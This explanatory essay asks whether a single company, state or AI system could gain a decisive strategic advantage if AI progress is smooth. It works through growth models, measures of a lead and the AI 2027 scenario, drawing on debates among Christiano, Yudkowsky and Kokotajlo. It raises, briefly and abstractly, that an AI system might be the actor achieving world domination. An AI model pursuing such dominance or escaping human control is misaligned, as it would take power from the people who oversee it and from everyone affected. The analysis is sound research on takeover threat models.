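# Can one actor gain a decisive advantage if AI progress is slow or continuous?

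## What do "continuous takeoff" and "decisive advantage" mean?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a modest influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Researchers disagree about how long a takeoff would last, how smoothly it would go and who would hold power afterward. In an older view, a single project builds an AI that improves itself so quickly that no rival can catch up. Many people now expect AI to improve in small steps at several companies and in several countries, and they conclude that these actors will stay close enough to check one another. Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on what "continuous takeoff" and "decisive advantage" mean, and people on different sides have used these terms differently.

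### Decisive strategic advantage

The usual term for dominance, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) defines an actor as having this advantage if it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor could be a state, an alliance, a company or an AI system.

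The word "enable" is important because the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, distinguishes having the ability from using it. He adds in his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck.

The usual historical example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Ben Walker retells it from Bostrom's book in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*. The United States could have threatened or attacked the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured doing so. Instead, the United States proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have put an international agency in charge of nuclear capacity. The plan collapsed, and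 the United States lost its monopoly after four years without having used it to dominate. Nobody knows whether an American attack would have succeeded, so the monopoly was at most close to a decisive advantage.

Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the era. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Decisive strategic advantage*, weapons that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be of little use today. The page adds that domination may be a much higher standard than destruction, since it may require safety from any attack that others could mount, now or later. A state that could destroy its rivals with nuclear missiles, but that they could destroy in return, does not meet that standard.

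A world is unipolar if one actor has decisive power, and multipolar if several actors can check each other. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top a "singleton". He writes that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. Calling a world "unipolar" therefore doesn't imply that things go well or badly.

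War is the obvious way to gain a decisive advantage. Forethought examines another way, outgrowing the world, in which an actor attacks no one but comes to produce more than all other economies combined, and eventually nearly all of the world's output.

### Continuous does not mean slow

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence, whether in weeks or in years. A takeoff is continuous if capabilities follow a trend that people could have extrapolated, with no project suddenly leaping far beyond it. The textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA describes continuity as a measure of surprise, and gives language models as an example of smooth progress, since each new one tends to be somewhat better than the last.

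A takeoff can be continuous and still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. The post discusses Tom Davidson, who modelled how growth in computing power would drive AI progress. He estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of jobs, counted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and up to a year more to reach significantly superhuman AI. That takeoff would be continuous but would finish in about four years. A slow takeoff with jumps is equally conceivable, in which AI stalls for a decade, improves suddenly, and stalls again.

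"Slow" has had more than one meaning. Bostrom used it for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, with "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year, regardless of the takeoff's total length. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes his wording.

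A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy currently grows at around 3%. If annual growth goes 5%, 10%, 20%, 35%, 60%, 100%, output multiplies by 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.35 × 1.60, or about 2.9, in the four years before the final one, so the takeoff counts as slow. If growth instead goes 3%, 3%, 4%, 6%, 100%, output rises by only 17% in the four years before the final one, and the takeoff is fast. Even in the "slow" case, the economy goes from ordinary growth to doubling in a year within about five years, which Bostrom's scheme would class as moderate.

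AI Impacts, a research group, checked the test against estimates of world output going back to prehistory. It found only two apparent cases in which output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other, which is less certain, was between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. So a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would have no precedent in the last five thousand years. But this history is a weak guide, because the early records are sparse and there have been few great accelerations.

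### Smooth progress can look abrupt in GDP

Christiano's test measures economic output, which can jump without a jump in AI. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains this by splitting the economy into what AI produces and what everything else produces. While the AI part is tiny, even very rapid growth in it barely changes the total. A reply to the post, evidently from Christiano, calculates where the boundary lies if AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that the two parts can be added together.

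The table applies that model to two cases of smooth growth in AI output, with human output fixed at 100. AI output triples every year in the first case and grows tenfold every year in the second.

| Year | AI output (tripling) | Total | AI output (tenfold) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 0.001 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 0.01 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 0.1 | 100.1 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 1.3 | 101.3 |
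| 4 | 100 | 200 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 125 | 225 |

In both cases the first one-year doubling runs from year 4 to year 5. With tripling each year, the total has almost doubled over the preceding four years, and any growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling, so the takeoff is slow. With tenfold growth, the total has risen by only an eighth over those four years, so the takeoff is fast. The boundary between slow and fast takeoff is near a threefold increase per year.

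At the time of the reply, Christiano thought AI's economic output was growing faster than that. He expected other things to slow the takeoff, including that people and AI produce more together than separately and that computers and other capital take time to build. AI systems working on AI research would speed it up. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with most of that probability on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast.

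Kokotajlo rejects GDP as a measure of takeoff. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argues that the date to worry about is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both that point and the acceleration in output, but perhaps through different capabilities and with different delays. To speed up the whole economy, someone has to design products, test them, build factories and displace established firms. The AI also has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run couldn't transform the economy, but it might be enough to guide a political faction to power. Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output didn't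 really pick up until around 1850.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of sudden takeoff, goes further in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He expects world GDP to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends. He grants that something is always continuous if one looks closely enough, but an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, it was almost critical and did not produce nearly as much power. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was unconvinced by the objection to GDP and still expected output to accelerate first, partly because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies.

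How much the objection matters depends on the route to dominance. If a country outgrew the world, the growth would be visible in its output, but an actor could win through weapons, hacking or political influence while the growth statistics look ordinary.

Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as small failures that serve as warnings, widespread alarm about AI risk, and capabilities spread over many projects. That may better describe what people care about. But it's awkward for this question because it partly defines a slow takeoff as one in which many projects share the lead, while Christiano's test leaves open how power is distributed.

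### Exponential and superexponential growth

Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays the same. Forethought estimates that countries' output has recently doubled roughly every 30 years. At that rate, output that starts at 1 reaches 2 after 30 years, 4 after 60 and 8 after 90.

Growth is superexponential when the growth rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each takes half as long, output reaches 2 after 30 years, 4 after 45, 8 after 52.5 and 16 after 56.25. The equation that Forethought uses for its illustrations behaves in this way:

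Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. With Y₀ = 1 and k = 1/60, the equation gives exactly the series above. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. With these values, output becomes infinite in year 60. A real economy would run into some limit first, so the equation is useful only before that point.

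Growth could become superexponential if an economy could quickly turn extra output into extra workers, which it can't do at present. With AGI, meaning AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do, it could turn output into more chips and so into more cognitive labour. Under full automation, when AI and robots can do the physical work as well, more output would mean more labour of every kind, which would produce still more output. Some arguments for dominance assume superexponential growth, but that premise is contested, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

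### Three ways to measure a lead

People often measure a lead in AI in months. This clock-time lead is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current position. An ideas lead is the number of useful discoveries that the leader has and the follower lacks. In Kokotajlo's example, a project with 100 secret discoveries is 90 ideas ahead of a project with 10. The capability ratio is the leader's output or research capacity divided by the follower's at the same moment.

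Kokotajlo separated the first two measures after realising he had confused them in his 2019 argument. He illustrates the difference with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other, it will still be three seconds ahead on the highway, but the distance between them will have grown.

The capability ratio can grow too, for example if the leader follows the superexponential path above and the follower takes the same path three years later.

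| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Clock-time lead | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 3 years | 1.05 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3 years | 1.1 |
| 45 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3 years | 1.2 |
| 54 | 10 | 6.7 | 3 years | 1.5 |
| 57 | 20 | 10 | 3 years | 2 |
| 59 | 60 | 15 | 3 years | 4 |

The follower ends up with a quarter of the leader's output, even though it never slows down or falls further behind in time. With exponential growth and a 30-year doubling time, the same three-year delay would keep the leader's output at about 1.07 times the follower's, so the widening here comes entirely from the acceleration. A lead in ideas can grow even under exponential growth, because a constant 7% lead amounts to more discoveries as the total stock grows.

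The table leaves out technological diffusion, the spread of technology to others through sale, publication, copying, leaks or theft. A follower that can copy does not have to develop everything itself, so its delay could shrink.

### The dispute

Two kinds of acceleration come up repeatedly in arguments about leads. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software, and the improved software does the next round of research, without needing more chips. This could in principle happen inside one company's data centres. In an industrial explosion, robots and factories build more robots and factories. That takes land, energy and raw materials, so a large country is better placed than a laboratory to start one.

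Neither requires a sudden jump in capability, so the two sides can agree that progress will be smooth and still disagree about whether one actor could gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo summarizes the view he disputes roughly as follows: jumps in technology are very rare, one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, trade and theft will spread each project's discoveries, and coalitions will form against the leader. People who hold this view often cite Christiano, who expects something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. In 2019, Kokotajlo accepted that forecast for the sake of argument but still gave a chance of over 30% that a single project would be able to take over the world, because he thought a short lead matters more when everything moves faster.

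Arithmetically, one actor can get far ahead even if progress is smooth. In the table above, the leader reaches four times the follower's output without any sudden jump. But that follower does not copy, trade, find allies or fight back, and the case for continued multipolarity rests on the expectation that real rivals would do these things.

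## Why would gradual progress leave several powers in contention?

The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 over whether one AI project could race ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected gradual progress, but he also expected the first advanced AIs to be uploaded human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Christiano has since replaced Hanson as the main defender of gradualism. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) revisits some of Hanson's arguments and adds new ones.

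The argument that several powers would remain in contention depends on the technological premise that someone always builds a weaker version of a powerful system first. It also depends on economic and political premises: no project innovates faster than the rest of the world combined, a project that hoards its discoveries falls behind those that sell theirs, and others can join forces against a frontrunner.

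### Weaker versions come first

A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Christiano infers that someone will build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The earlier AI would already transform the world, making growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the later one would.

He also makes the argument in terms of money, in a passage Yudkowsky answers in Yudkowsky and Christiano. Suppose a project can raise $100 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone else could have raised $50 billion to train an AI that would merely transform it, and could have made enormous profits. Similarly, if the later AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, the earlier one would have given its owner a large military advantage, which the earlier owner could use to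 take the later project's assets. So anyone on the verge of a decisive advantage should already face rich and well-armed rivals.

In this argument, whether an AI gives its owner a decisive advantage depends on how good everyone else's AI is. Christiano thinks that even a fairly crude general AI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018, but he expects it to arrive in a world full of AI that is nearly as good. According to a reconstruction of his reasoning in *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on the personal wiki Issawiki, the runners-up can fight back fairly effectively and will soon reach the leader's present capability, although the leader will have advanced further by then.

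Yudkowsky denies that similar technologies have similar effects. He points out that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year before it and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also objects to Christiano's claim that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, again using the example of a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations. If each leads to 1.001, it grows by about the same factor, even though the two reactors are nearly identical.

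Christiano and Yudkowsky both take the example of humans and chimpanzees seriously. Chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of ours, but chimpanzees are far worse at making technology. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for technological ability, so nothing favored an ape a tenth as good at engineering as a person. He expects AI companies, by contrast, to try to make their systems useful at every stage. Yudkowsky thinks the example still shows that a small change in design can produce much broader abilities, whether or not anyone was aiming for them.

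Christiano also expects the field to be crowded by the time AI is powerful enough to matter. Big jumps are easier in areas where people haven't spent much money, and he thinks this helps explain DeepMind's rapid progress in Go. In 2021, he guessed that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected the total to reach trillions. One project would then have trouble finding large improvements that everyone else had missed.

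If Yudkowsky is right, the argument that several powers would stay in contention fails at this first step, because rivals with technology similar to the leader's could still have far less power. The argument's other premises matter only if progress is gradual.

### Innovating faster than everyone else

Kokotajlo describes an argument he often hears when he says one actor could gain a decisive advantage. To take over the world, a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. A superintelligence could do that if everyone else were unaided humans. But in a gradual takeoff, everyone else's research speeds up too. One project could pull away from the others only if it was already out-innovating all of them combined before the acceleration began, which seems very unlikely.

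Kokotajlo answers that the leader doesn't need to make more discoveries than everyone else combined, because it can use whatever the others publish. In his model, each project can use all public discoveries plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private discoveries can use the most overall. Suppose nine projects make 10 discoveries a year each and publish them all, while a tenth makes 12 and keeps them secret. The tenth project makes less than an eighth of the discoveries, but it can use 102 a year, while each of the others can use only 90.

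Christiano objected that this leaves out trade, since most projects pay to use many of other people's private innovations. The table adds trade to the example. In the second and third rows, the nine open projects publish half of their discoveries and license the other half to one another.

| What the nine projects do | Discoveries the secretive project can use each year | Discoveries each of the nine can use each year |
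|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 102 | 90 |
| Publish half, license half to one another only | 57 | 90 |
| Publish half, license half to anyone who pays | 102, if it can afford the licences | 90 |

Kokotajlo later found a different problem with his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he concludes that a lead measured in time tends to shrink if most progress comes from outside the leading project.

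A single project could become dominant even though it is unlikely to out-innovate the rest of the world, because it may be able to use most of the world's research as well as its own. Whether it can depends on how much research others publish and whether it can buy access to what they don't.

### Selling and reinvesting

Christiano thinks a secretive project would run short of money. A company sells access to its technology and spends the income on developing more. It also has to buy chips, energy and other companies' technology. A company that refuses to sell will therefore end up with less technology than competitors that do. In his view, selling is the faster way to grow until a company makes up a large fraction of the world economy.

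Kokotajlo accepts that this holds in the long run but thinks a few years of secrecy might be enough. He thinks a leading AI project could run for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government. He notes that DeepMind had never made a profit by 2019 and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

Faster economic growth makes a short technological lead more valuable, but it also makes it more expensive for a project to keep its technology secret instead of selling it. Suppose two projects each spend $10 billion a year. One sells its technology and reinvests the income, and the other keeps its technology secret and gets a fixed $10 billion a year from its backers. If the seller's budget grows by 10% a year, it spends about $13 billion a year after three years, and the secretive project's better technology might make up for the difference. If an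 AI boom doubles the seller's budget every year, it spends $80 billion a year after three years, while the secretive project still spends $10 billion.

A company could avoid this choice between income and secrecy by selling the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A government can instead tax the whole economy and spend the revenue on a secret project. The project's budget would then grow along with everyone else's sales.

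Even where the argument works, it shows only that hoarding is a bad strategy. Christiano acknowledged that a company could still take over the world simply by selling products, if its technology made it far more productive than everyone else. Kokotajlo was more sceptical, because he expected such a company to attract attention until governments nationalised or taxed it, or competitors copied it.

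### Scale, and the exception for states

Kokotajlo suggested that if AI progress depends mainly on computing power, the project with the most might pull ahead for as long as its funds lasted. Christiano replied that having more computing power than everyone else combined would require a large fraction of the world's spending, because so much of that spending would go to computers by then. An actor that big would be more like a coalition of states than a company.

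Kokotajlo had meant something weaker, a project with more computing power than any other but only a small share of the world's total. Christiano thought that if such a project could take over the world through scale alone, that would imply a gigantic market failure, because investors should already have merged the smaller projects or poured money into the largest one. He didn't think such a failure was impossible, but he thought anyone who predicted it should explain why it would happen.

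A project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for roughly one part in 100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times relative to everyone else to match their combined size. Explaining only the last two or three doublings leaves most of that growth unexplained. Kokotajlo doesn't think small size rules out a decisive advantage, however, because small groups have often gained control of much larger ones.

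The argument from scale is much weaker for a large state, which already produces a substantial share of world output. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes Christiano as agreeing that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He added that this would tend to take less and less time if economic and technological progress accelerated. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had thought they disagreed about states as well as companies.

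Christiano's argument is mainly about companies and other small projects. People who cite him to argue that gradual progress will keep the great powers in balance are claiming more than he does.

### The Industrial Revolution

The usual precedent for a multipolar takeoff is the Industrial Revolution. The countries that industrialised first became much more powerful, but none of them came to rule the rest. Kokotajlo notes that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. New weapons didn't give one country a lasting monopoly either. Iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, but other countries with suitable shipyards could build steamships too.

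The leading states also held each other back. Kokotajlo thinks any great power of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted, and that the same was true forty years earlier and forty years later.

This is evidence that rapid technological change can leave several powers in contention. But only a handful of states took part in that balance of power, and between them they ruled or dominated much of the rest of the world. Multipolarity did little to protect countries that had not industrialised.

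Growth was also slower than people expect in an AI takeoff. If output grows at 2% a year, a country 20 years behind an otherwise identical leader still produces about two-thirds as much. A rival with two-thirds of the leader's resources can put up a serious fight, especially if it has allies. The precedent is less reassuring if AI speeds up growth so much that a far shorter delay could leave a rival with a tenth of the leader's resources.

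### When is a rival only slightly behind?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which the leading AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. He objects that it implicitly assumes this AI gains "godlike" powers while other people's ability to defend themselves hardly improves. But in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he pointed out that superexponential growth would widen a small gap in power even if everyone's AI improves.

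A leader's advantage in research speed can grow even if its rival stays exactly six months behind. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano describes a takeoff in which AI doubles the whole field's research speed, doubles it again after another six months, then again after three months, and so on. Suppose instead that one project follows this path alone and a rival follows it six months later, with no sharing between them. When the leader reaches four times the original speed, the rival is half as fast as the leader. It is a third as fast when the leader reaches eight times the original speed, and a fifth as fast when the leader reaches sixteen times.

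Christiano's first premise is partly right. The rival does have a slightly older version of the leader's AI, but the rival's military capabilities are "almost as great" only if AI improves little in six months, which may be true early in a takeoff but not later.

The premise about the rest of the world combined stays true for longer. If the leader had nine such rivals, their combined research speed would be 4.5 times the leader's when each had half its speed, and still 1.8 times when each had a fifth. About three weeks after that, the leader would be as fast as all nine together. These figures overstate the rivals' combined speed, because they assume that the rivals share everything and never duplicate each other's work.

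Even if its rivals are far less capable, the leader has reason to sell its services and reinvest the income as long as it has to pay others for chips, energy and technology. Faster growth makes this outside income more important. This is the most robust part of the case against a secretive company gaining a decisive advantage. It applies much less to a state, or to a company that can sell its services without revealing its methods.

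The premise about coalitions is the most sensitive to acceleration. In the example, the rivals fall from half the leader's speed to a fifth of it in four and a half months. An alliance that was clearly stronger than the leader when its members began negotiating might therefore be barely stronger by the time they agreed to act.

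## What is a lead of a few months worth when growth accelerates?

The value of a lead depends on how much changes while it lasts. A car maker six months behind its rival sells nearly the same car, but a country 30 years behind in military technology might not be able to fight on roughly equal terms. Kokotajlo's 2019 case for a decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff rests on this contrast. If AI packs decades of progress into a few years or months, a lead of months might be worth as much as a lead of decades used to be.

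### Thirty years in a few months

Kokotajlo claims that several times in the last 300 years, one state could have taken over the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier, though no state was ever 30 years ahead of all its rivals. He then takes Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At that pace, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years, so a lead of that length should be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

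He makes the historical claim more precise with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A gap of 400 points gives the stronger side a 91% chance of winning, and a 300-point gap gives it 85%. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany was about 400 points above Poland in 1939, and that the Axis powers were about 300 points below the rest of the world combined in 1941. He also guesses that the whole of 1939 Germany, transported to 1910, would have been about 400 points above the entire world.

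Chess ratings come from the results of many games, but nobody can run wars between 1939 and 1910, so these numbers only express Kokotajlo's judgement. A 91% chance of winning a war also falls short of complete world domination, because the winner would still have to control the countries it defeated.

Kokotajlo also had to show that a project could get far enough ahead. He imagined a leader that starts about a year ahead of the second-best project, which he thought was normal in technology. Sales, leaks and spying then shrink the lead to six months midway through the takeoff. He equated those six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, which is Christiano's range, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years. For a six-month lead to equal 30 years, progress has to be 60 times faster, which is in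 the upper half of that range.

His estimate of a 30% chance or more covers all of these steps. He later retracted his argument about how a leader keeps its lead, but in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he still thinks a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough. He conjectures that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as technological progress speeds up.

### Would a thirty-year lead have been enough?

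Much of Kokotajlo's evidence comes from weapons. He describes a series of warships, starting with iron steamships, and thinks a single ship of each new type could have defeated an entire fleet of the previous type. He also thinks that in a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, the newer planes would be limited only by how much ammunition they could carry. He adds that small, technologically advanced countries often beat much larger empires in the colonial period. He admits that he is no historian, and he cites no sources for these examples.

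The naval claim does fit the Battle of Hampton Roads in the American Civil War. In March 1862, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two large wooden Union warships in an afternoon. The next day, the Union ironclad *Monitor* fought it to a draw. The Confederates' advantage over wooden ships was overwhelming, but they had the only ironclad in the battle for just a day. Even a navy that can sink every other ship still needs fuel, bases and soldiers to conquer anything on land.

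One reader objected that the example of Germany in 1910 ignores this kind of dependence. Germany in 1939 had too little fuel and munitions in reserve to finish conquering western Europe, and the industries of 1910 could not have supplied fuel and steel in the quantity or quality its army needed. Tsarist Russia could not have sold Germany the goods that the Soviet Union sold it until 1941. On this view, the German tanks would have beaten everything they met until they ran out of fuel.

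Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe before its own economy collapsed or, failing that, reorganised its industry within a year or two and then conquered the world. After more argument, he conceded that the objector might be right.

Military history gives the objection some support. In *Supplying War* (1977), the historian Martin van Creveld describes how European armies once lived largely off the land they marched through but came to depend on ammunition and other supplies from home during the First World War. An army sent back from 1939 to 1910 could have seized food and coal, but it would not have found shells that fitted its guns.

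An AI project with a long lead would have a milder form of this problem. Its designs might be decades ahead, but it would have to build them with existing factories, mines and power stations. Unlike a country dropped into the past, it would already have suppliers that make what it needs.

The lead an actor needs also depends on its size. Kokotajlo's historical cases are mostly great powers, while his conclusion is about AI projects. When AI Impacts' Katja Grace pressed him on this, he guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably have taken over the world of 1920, but he was less sure about the world of 1970. So a country of just over a million people might need a lead of 50 to 100 years rather than 30. At 100 times the speed, that would be 6 to 12 months instead of four.

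### Turning months into a ratio

"Ten times faster" is a loose measure of acceleration, and doubling times allow a more exact one. Suppose the follower takes exactly the same path as the leader, L months later, and neither learns anything from the other. If output doubles every d months, the leader has completed L/d more doublings than the follower, so the capability ratio is

R = 2^(L/d)

The value of a lead depends only on how many doublings it spans. If everything happens ten times faster, a lead one-tenth as long puts the leader ahead by the same ratio, which agrees with Kokotajlo's conjecture.

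The calculation is different on a hyperbolic path, the kind of superexponential growth in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the leader's next doubling takes d months, its output would become infinite in d + d/2 + d/4 + ... = 2d months, and the follower's in 2d + L months. Output on this path is inversely proportional to the time remaining, so the ratio is

R = (2d + L) / 2d = 1 + L/(2d)

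The table gives the ratio for a six-month lead.

| Time until the leader's output next doubles | Ratio if growth is exponential | Ratio if growth is hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 3 months | 4 | 2 |
| 1 month | 64 | 4 |

The results in the last row differ so much because the two leaders grew at different rates over the past six months. A leader whose output doubled every month has completed six doublings in that time. A leader on the hyperbolic path whose next doubling will take one month needed two months for its last doubling and four for the one before. It has completed only two doublings in six months, so it has only four times the follower's output.

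A short doubling time therefore helps the leader much more if it lasts. Suppose the doubling time for output falls to a month and then stays there. The leader's advantage then rises from 4 times to about 20 times after three months, and to 64 times after six.

Fast growth might also end before the leader can get that far ahead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which AI suddenly makes AI research 100 times faster, so the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every 3.65 days instead of every year. But research might hit diminishing returns and physical limits after only 5 to 10 halvings, which would take 18 to 37 days.

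At one doubling every 3.65 days, a six-month lead is 50 doublings, so the exponential formula would give a ratio of 2^50, or about a million billion. The actual ratio could reach at most somewhere between 2^5 and 2^10, or about 32 to 1,000, because no further improvement is available. The leader would have this advantage for about five months. The follower would then go through the same burst and catch up within weeks, unless the leader had used the time to stop it.

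### Six months in *AI 2027*

The rest of *AI 2027* is a scenario in which a short lead becomes very valuable. A fictional American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and China's leading company is about six months behind it in mid-2026. The scenario measures the acceleration with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". If the multiplier is 5, OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would have in five weeks without help from AI. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take but leaves out the gains from adding computing power.

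Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate the multiplier at 5 for AI that can do the job of the best human coder, 25 for AI that can do the job of the best human AI researcher, 250 for AI vastly better than any human researcher, and 2,000 for AI vastly better than people at every cognitive task. OpenBrain passes through all four stages between March and December 2027. The table compares it with a hypothetical rival that follows the same path six months later. The rival's figures are ranges because the scenario gives the multiplier only at certain dates.

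| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | Rival's multiplier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 5 | 1.5 to 2 | about 3 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 3 to 5 | 5 to 8 |
| November 2027 | 250 | 5 to 25 | 10 to 50 |
| December 2027 | 2,000 | 5 to 25 | 80 to 400 |

As on the hyperbolic path, most of the advantage comes at the end. For most of 2027, several rivals could do about as much research as OpenBrain if they pooled their work, but by December matching OpenBrain would take at least 80 of them.

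Davidson thinks the six-month gap in *AI 2027* corresponds to about six orders of magnitude of effective compute, as if the leader could train its AI with a million times as much computing power. Effective compute expresses better software as an equivalent increase in computing power. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's takeoff model calculates it by multiplying the computing power used in training by the efficiency of the software. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute on the same chips rises tenfold, or by one order of magnitude.

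Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* proposes a rule for converting effective compute into researchers: each order of magnitude lets a company run three times as many copies of its AI at 1.25 times the speed, and also makes each copy more capable. Over six orders of magnitude, the number of copies rises by a factor of 3^6, or 729, which the post rounds to 1,000, and speed by a factor of 1.25^6, or about 4.

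Davidson gives the same figures for the six-month gap. The leader would have the equivalent of 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and smarter by perhaps twice the gap between a median expert and a top one. He considers this far larger than any advantage the United States has had over China in the last 70 years.

In Redwood Research's example, a company that has just automated its AI research starts with the equivalent of a million of the best human researchers. After six orders of magnitude of further progress, it has the equivalent of four billion, each well beyond the human range. Redwood estimates about a 50% chance that these AIs would transform technology within a year as much as an extreme form of atomically precise manufacturing would (factories that assemble products atom by atom). But Redwood calls the whole calculation speculative, and its evidence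 for how quickly AI becomes more capable includes the difference between GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores on exams for people.

Multiplying research labour by 4,000 would speed up progress by less than 4,000 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI able to do all of a company's coding would speed up the coding by about 100 times but research overall by only five. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next.

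These advantages also depend heavily on takeoff speed. The Redwood Research post forecasts six orders of magnitude of progress in the first year after AI research is fully automated, half the pace Davidson finds in *AI 2027*. If progress is even over that year, a six-month lead is worth three orders of magnitude. The leader then has 27 times as many AI researchers working about twice as fast, which amounts to around 50 times the follower's research labour. At the faster pace, the same lead would give it several thousand times as much, so halving the takeoff speed shrinks the advantage by a factor of more than 50.

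Nobody knows the speed that precisely, and people disagree about whether AI can accelerate research this much at all. *AI 2027* says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. Its 80% range for reaching the final stage runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

AI Futures Project, which includes some of the same people, has since moved its median date for full automation of coding about three to five years later. Co-author Eli Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence will follow within one year, and a 60% chance within three. In *AI 2027*, the progress multiplier rises 400-fold in nine months between roughly the same two milestones. If the same rise took one year at a constant exponential rate, a six-month lead would make the leader's multiplier 20 times the follower's. If it took three years, the same lead would make it less than 3 times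 the follower's.

### How large a ratio is decisive?

A ratio of output or research speed does not directly measure relative military power. At 2% annual growth, a 30-year lead makes an economy only about 1.8 times as large as an otherwise identical follower. If Kokotajlo is right that a state with such a lead could historically have defeated the whole world, better weapons must have mattered far more than greater output.

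Suppose weapons improve as much with each doubling of output as they did then. A six-month lead would give the same 1.8-fold ratio once output doubled every seven months under exponential growth, or about every four months on the hyperbolic path. But both sides would begin an AI takeoff with arsenals built over decades, and a lead in research would take time to become a lead in weapons because the leader would have to test new designs and manufacture them in large numbers.

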